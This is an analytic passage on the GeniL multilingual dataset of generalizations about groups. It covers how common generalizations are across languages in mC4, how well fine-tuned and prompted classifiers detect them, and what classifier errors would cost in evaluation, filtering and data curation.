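The rates apply only to sentences that contain a listed pair of group and trait words, so they do not measure how common generalizations are in Hindi or Bengali as a whole. A writer can also generalize about a group using a trait that is not on the list, or spread the generalization over two sentences.

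The rates also don't describe all the co-occurrences in mC4, because the limit of 15 sentences per pair gives rare pairs more weight than they have on the web. For example, if one pair appears in 10,000 sentences and forms a generalization in 2% of them, while another appears in 15 and does so in 20%, the expected rate in a sample of 15 sentences from each is 11%. The rate in the full text is 203 out of 10,015, or 2%. A count over the web could therefore be off by much more than 17-fold if common pairs form generalizations less often than rare ones, or by much less if they do so more often.

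The word pairs and annotators differed between languages, so the results don't show that Bengali speakers stereotype people more than Hindi speakers do. Davani and colleagues suggest that generalizations could be more explicit or easier to detect in some languages, or that the differences could reflect which sources mC4 includes.

The way mC4 was built makes the last explanation plausible. Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020), in *mT5*, assembled it from 71 monthly scrapes of the public web and sorted the pages by language, not by country, so the Portuguese sentences may come from Portugal even though the pairs reflect Brazilian opinion. They also removed pages containing words from a list of "bad words", which probably excluded some of the most abusive text. They kept only pages with at least three lines of 200 characters or more, which would exclude many short posts.

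mC4's text was sorted by language fairly accurately for widely used languages. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, had volunteers check samples from 48 of mC4's language collections. On average, 16% of the sentences were in the wrong language and 11% were not language. When weighted by the size of each collection, the figures fell to 2.3% and 5.0%. The weighted figures are more relevant to GeniL because it mostly covers widely used languages.

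Translation is harder to rule out, because a translated sentence can be in the right language but express the view of someone writing in another. In the paper's Hindi example, the writer complains that the media have taught "us" to think of Russians as lazy drunks with nothing but "fools and roads". "Fools and roads" is a Russian saying about Russia, and the Hindi is awkward, so the sentence looks like a machine translation of a Russian's complaint, but it still counts towards the Hindi rate.

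Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, matched 6.4 billion web sentences across 90 languages. They found that 17.5% of French sentences and 9.4% of English ones had a counterpart in at least one other language, which could be either the original or the translation. They concluded that machine translations make up a large part of the web in less widely used languages. Some subjects are also translated more widely than others. Conversation and opinion accounted for 22.5% of the English sentences that existed in just two languages, but 40.1% of those that existed in eight or more. Conversation and opinion may well contain more generalizations than, for example, product descriptions.

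According to *MameLoshnLM* (2026), at least 29.8% of mC4's Yiddish documents appear to be machine-translated. Yiddish is not one of GeniL's languages, and the share is probably lower in languages with as much original writing online as French or Spanish, but nobody has measured it for the GeniL sentences.

These rates do not predict how often a language model generalizes. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) measured this separately by having three small models answer about 376,000 questions from Reddit forums linked to seven countries. A fourth model judged whether each answer contained generalizing language, and found it in at most about 15% of any model's answers. All three models answered the same questions, but Ministral generalized most, followed by Gemma and then Llama, in 19 of the 21 combinations of country and subject tested, so the rate evidently depends on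 the model.

The 15% counts whole answers, so it is not comparable with GeniL's 5.9%. If each sentence in a ten-sentence answer had an independent 1.6% chance of generalizing, about 15% of answers would contain a generalization. The judge also applied the "generalizing" label too readily. When Pawar and colleagues had two people check its labels, each accepted only 71% of the "generalizing" ones.

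## How well trained classifiers detect generalizations

Annotators can't read everything a language model writes, so Davani and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the annotators' labels. Such a classifier scores each sentence by how likely it is to be generalizing, and flags those above a chosen threshold.

### Measuring the search for something rare

Suppose that 59 of 1,000 sentences generalize, which matches the average rate in GeniL, and that a classifier flags 80 sentences, of which 45 generalize. Its precision, the share of flagged sentences that generalize, is 45/80, or 56%. Its recall, the share of generalizing sentences that it flags, is 45/59, or 76%.

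Accuracy, the share of all sentences that a classifier gets right, would be misleading here because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 94.1% accurate. This classifier, with 35 false alarms and 14 misses, is 95.1% accurate.

Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall. PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall at every threshold. Davani and colleagues report it on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 100.

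The score for random guessing depends on how rare the target is. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives it as *P*/(*P* + *N*), where *P* is the number of positive cases and *N* the number of negative ones. Random guessing would therefore score about 5.9 on GeniL as a whole, not 50, with a range from 1.9 in Hindi to 8.7 in Bengali.

### Training in one language or nine

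Davani and colleagues fine-tuned two of Google's multilingual language models, mT5-XXL and PaLM-2-S, by continuing the models' training on labeled examples. They used 70% of each language's sentences for training, 10% for validation and 20% for the final test. mT5 was originally trained on mC4, the source of GeniL's sentences, so its training data may have included some test sentences, though not their labels.

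Prabhakaran and his colleagues compared classifiers trained on three datasets. The first contained only the English sentences. The second added machine translations of those sentences, as a team might do if it could not afford to annotate other languages. The third contained the annotated sentences in all nine languages.

| Language | Chance | mT5, English only | mT5, plus translation | mT5, multilingual | PaLM, English only | PaLM, plus translation | PaLM, multilingual |
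|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.9 | 45.1 | 45.8 | 57.8 | 46.4 | 42.6 | 57.9 |
| French | 8.0 | 65.2 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 60.9 | 60.0 | 75.6 |
| Spanish | 3.5 | 66.1 | 55.9 | 71.9 | 67.6 | 70.4 | 68.5 |
| English | 7.7 | 70.8 | 66.1 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 58.9 | 67.3 |
| Hindi | 1.9 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 65.7 | 52.8 | 44.4 | 64.9 |
| Portuguese | 5.4 | 54.5 | 58.4 | 65.3 | 49.5 | 52.6 | 63.0 |
| Malay | 7.7 | 27.0 | 36.1 | 58.9 | 34.2 | 37.7 | 57.9 |
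| Arabic | 5.1 | 19.1 | 23.9 | 48.2 | 30.1 | 21.6 | 46.5 |
| Indonesian | 2.5 | 24.4 | 19.4 | 31.7 | 20.0 | 29.9 | 43.2 |
| Bengali | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 15.6 | 13.7 | 7.8 | 17.8 |

The paper's abstract gives an overall PR-AUC of 58.7, but that number does not appear in its results table, where the highest overall score is 57.9.

Training on annotated data in many languages raised the overall score by about 12 points for both models. Malay and Arabic gained most: mT5's score rose by about 32 points in Malay and 29 in Arabic. French and Spanish gained less because classifiers trained only on English already did fairly well on them.

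Translation was much less reliable. It raised mT5's Malay score by 9 points but lowered its Spanish score by 10, and in Indonesian it lowered mT5's score and raised PaLM's. Davani and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that a label may no longer fit after translation. The Indonesian phrase *orang Prancis*, for example, can mean one French person or French people in general.

Davani and colleagues write that multilingual training gave the best results in every language, but their table has two exceptions. mT5 did better in English when trained on English alone, and PaLM did better in Spanish with translated data. The Spanish difference is only 1.9 points on a test set with about 35 generalizing sentences, and the table has no margins of error, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

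The multilingual training set was also larger, with about 35,600 sentences compared with 8,000 in English. Size probably isn't the main reason for the gain, since translation also enlarged the training set, but the overall score stayed almost the same for mT5 and fell for PaLM.

The way the team split the data is a more serious concern. GeniL has up to 15 sentences for each pair of group and trait words, and the paper doesn't specify whether the team put all of a pair's sentences in the same set. If Spanish sentences about Russians and vodka were in both the training and test sets, a classifier could score well partly by memorizing that this pair often forms a generalization. It would then do worse on pairs that weren't in its training set.

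### Why three languages lag behind

Bengali, Indonesian and Arabic have the lowest scores, and Bengali's are by far the lowest of the three. Its best score, 17.8, is only about twice the chance level. Three of the four scores from classifiers trained without Bengali annotations are slightly below chance, so training on English did not help those classifiers in Bengali.

Hindi's best score, 65.7, is far above its chance level of 1.9. But if the split was proportional, the Hindi test set had only about 19 generalizing sentences, so each one found or missed would change recall by about 5 percentage points. The Bengali test set had about 86, so bad luck is a less likely explanation for its low score.

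Annotators also agreed least in Bengali, Indonesian and Arabic. Davani and colleagues suggest that the labels in these languages may be of lower quality, or that the task may be harder in them for both people and classifiers. Either would lower the scores. Unreliable labels give the classifier bad examples to learn from and also cause some of its correct answers to be counted as wrong.

Low agreement can't fully explain the Bengali scores, though, because the best Arabic score is higher, at 48.2, even though Arabic annotators agreed slightly less than Bengali ones. The two models may have been weaker in Bengali to begin with. Or the Bengali annotators may have had a different idea of what counts as a generalization, which would explain why training on English helped so much in Hindi, a related language, and so little in Bengali.

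The paper's Bengali example fits that second possibility. It accuses a politician, Rashed Khan Menon, of siding with a religious minority by portraying a movement of devout Muslims as a Pakistani plot. The annotators labeled it as mentioning a generalization, but it is hard to see which one. A single example is weak evidence about 4,941 sentences. Testing the classifiers only on sentences where all three annotators agreed would better show how much the labels contribute to the classifiers' errors.

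### Finding the group, the trait and the writer's view

The team also trained classifiers for three related tasks: deciding whether a sentence promotes or only mentions a generalization, finding the words for the group, and finding the words for the trait. The sentences had no markings to show where those words were. The measure was F1, which combines precision and recall at a single threshold:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

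The classifier in the invented example would have an F1 of 65%.

Bengali, Arabic and Indonesian again had the lowest scores. Classifiers for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese did relatively well at distinguishing sentences that promote a generalization from those that only mention one, whichever training set the team used. In French, Spanish and Portuguese they were much worse at finding the group and the trait, although multilingual training made up much of the difference.

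This pattern makes sense if phrases that distance a writer from a belief, such as "people think", work similarly across these languages, while the names of groups and traits have to be learned separately in each. Davani and colleagues propose combining their classifiers with lists of known stereotypes. To look up a generalization on such a list, a program must identify its group and trait, so multilingual annotations matter even where English data is enough to detect that a sentence generalizes.

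### What mistakes would cost

Davani and colleagues propose using the classifiers to evaluate language models, filter their outputs and select their training data. An error rate that is tolerable in one of these uses can be harmful in another.

For evaluation, what matters most is whether the errors are consistent. The classifier in the invented example counts 80 generalizations when there are 59. A researcher who knew its precision and recall could correct the total:

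80 × 0.5625 / 0.763 ≈ 59

But that works only if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates on the new text, and precision falls when generalizations are rarer. Suppose only 1% of a model's sentences contain generalizations. Among 10,000 sentences, the same classifier would find 76 of the 100 generalizations but wrongly flag about 368 other sentences, so its precision would fall from 56% to 17%. Generalizations could well be rarer in ordinary text, because every GeniL sentence contains a group word and a trait word from a list, while most ordinary sentences do not. Comparing languages would be even riskier, because a difference between a model's French and Bengali counts could reflect the Bengali classifier's poor performance.

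When a classifier filters outputs, each false alarm blocks a harmless answer and each miss lets a generalization reach the user. Even a mediocre classifier can be much better than matching words. In the invented example, a filter that blocked every listed pair would stop all 1,000 sentences, 941 of them wrongly. The classifier would wrongly stop 35, but it would let 14 generalizations through. A filter meant to allow sentences that only mention a generalization must also distinguish them from sentences that endorse one, which adds another source of error.

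Consistent mistakes can matter a lot in training data, although a single one matters little among billions of sentences. If a classifier wrongly flags many harmless sentences about one nationality, filtering them out will leave the model with less ordinary information about those people. Davani and colleagues report their classifiers' scores by language, not by group, so their results don't show whether the classifiers have this fault, as co-occurrence counts do.

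Davani and colleagues suggest that curators can rebalance the data or publish statistics about it instead of deleting what they flag. A later project, *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025), gives curators more information than a single label. It has a language model look for words naming a group by gender, race, age or religion, copy out what the sentence claims about that group, and judge whether the wording is abstract ("They are not able to do anything") or concrete ("she kicks him").

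### Generalizations that the classifiers miss

The classifiers work on one sentence at a time, so they miss generalizations that span two sentences. Davani and colleagues give the example "I met a French man at the train station. Of course, he was rude!" The first sentence is harmless and the second doesn't name a group, but "of course" implies that Frenchmen can be expected to be rude. A classifier that read whole paragraphs could in principle catch this, but GeniL has no labeled paragraphs to train it on.

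Writers can also leave the group or the trait unstated. A warning to "watch your wallet" in a certain neighborhood may rely on a stereotype about its residents. This gap is serious because stereotypes are often less explicit than hate speech and can seem normal to the people who repeat them (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025, *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*).

GeniL's word pairs are mostly about nationalities and regional groups, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would detect generalizations about women, old people or people with disabilities.

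Davani and colleagues warn against treating a sentence as free of generalizations because the classifier did not flag it. In the invented example, 14 of the 920 unflagged sentences generalize, not counting generalizations that are implied or spread over two sentences. A company could truthfully report that a classifier found no generalizations in its model's answers even though the answers contain some. Davani and colleagues also acknowledge that someone could deliberately use the dataset to produce generalizations about particular groups.

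### Language models as judges

mT5 and PaLM 2 are now old models, and researchers often skip this kind of training altogether. They give a general-purpose language model written instructions and ask it to judge the text. Görge and colleagues, for example, had models fill in a checklist for each sentence, including whether it describes one person's behavior in a particular situation, a lasting trait of that person, or a lasting trait of the whole group. Larger models did better, and so did prompts with more worked examples. The models were better at identifying the group than at classifying what the sentence said about it.

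Pawar and colleagues used this approach in FRANZ, their 2026 system for auditing how models phrase their answers. Their judge, Llama-3.1-70B, checks whether an answer names a group, whether it uses a grammatical form typical of generalizations, such as a plural without "the", and whether it ascribes a lasting characteristic to the group as a whole. Because the judge processes the entire answer, it could in principle detect the remark about the Frenchman at the station, although these criteria are better suited to explicit statements. It doesn't check whether the answer endorses the generalization, so it doesn't distinguish promoting a generalization from mentioning one.

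Two people checked the judge's labels and accepted 71% of the "generalizing" ones and 98% to 100% of the "non-generalizing" ones. These rates leave the judge's recall uncertain. If it flagged 100 of 1,000 answers, 71 of them correctly, and was wrong about 2% of the other 900, it would have missed 18 generalizing answers, and its recall would be about 80%. The checkers saw the judge's label before deciding whether it was right, which may have made them more likely to agree. They checked answers from only one of the three models in the audit, and not the one whose answers the judge flagged most often.

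Pawar and colleagues cite GeniL but did not use its data, and they took their criteria from later work by the psychologist Camiel Beukeboom. Their test therefore doesn't show how well a prompted model would do on GeniL's sentences.

Fine-tuned models sometimes detect stereotypes much better than prompted ones. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) introduces StereoDetect, an English dataset made mainly by rewriting sentences from two earlier datasets. It separates stereotypes from neutral statements, bias, and anti-stereotypes, which are generalizations that contradict what a society expects, such as "Football players are weak". Among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, the highest F1 for stereotypes was 0.57 with prompting alone and 0.90 after fine-tuning.

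That fine-tuned score may overstate how well the classifier detects generalizations. Many of the neutral sentences came from Wikipedia, so a classifier could learn to recognize an encyclopedia's style instead of the absence of a generalization. Shejole and Bhattacharyya also found that detectors trained on other datasets did badly on theirs, and that one of them labeled "Humans eat food" a stereotype. A classifier trained on GeniL might also do badly on text from a different source.

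Shejole and Bhattacharyya argue that a program can recognize a generalization, but not a stereotype, about a group missing from its training data. Their paper doesn't cite GeniL, but the argument supports the decision to detect generalizations and leave stereotypes to a separate list.

Language models are still unreliable at judging which beliefs are stereotypes in a particular society. Spliethöver, Lötfering and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural (In)Competence*, gave four models statements from the *SHADES* dataset and asked whether each was a recognized stereotype in the United States, the Netherlands or China. For example, "Mexicans are lazy and don't get far" is recognized in the United States but not in the other two countries. Every statement contains a stereotype from somewhere, so detecting a generalization isn't enough to answer correctly.

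The models labeled far too many statements as stereotypes. With English prompts, they correctly rejected only 13% to 21% of the statements that are not recognized stereotypes in the United States. GPT-5.2 was among the worst, but the researchers had switched off its reasoning. Newer models may do better. All four models judged American stereotypes better with Dutch prompts than with English ones. Spliethöver and colleagues suspect that safety training, which is probably strongest in English, makes models too quick to call a statement a stereotype.

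They did not use GeniL either, but their results are a reason to keep lists that local people have checked, even if a language model is used to detect generalizations. They also warn that weak detectors could make a biased system look fair, much as Davani and colleagues warned about unflagged sentences. The models they tested would mostly make a system look more biased than it is.

Neither a detector nor a list shows how much harm a statement does. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) compared how harmful people and language models rated stereotypes that models had produced in open-ended writing. The rank correlation was 0.62, where 1 would mean that people and models ranked the stereotypes identically. They disagreed most about particular kinds of attribute, so a developer who relied on a model's ratings could consistently misjudge some kinds of stereotype.
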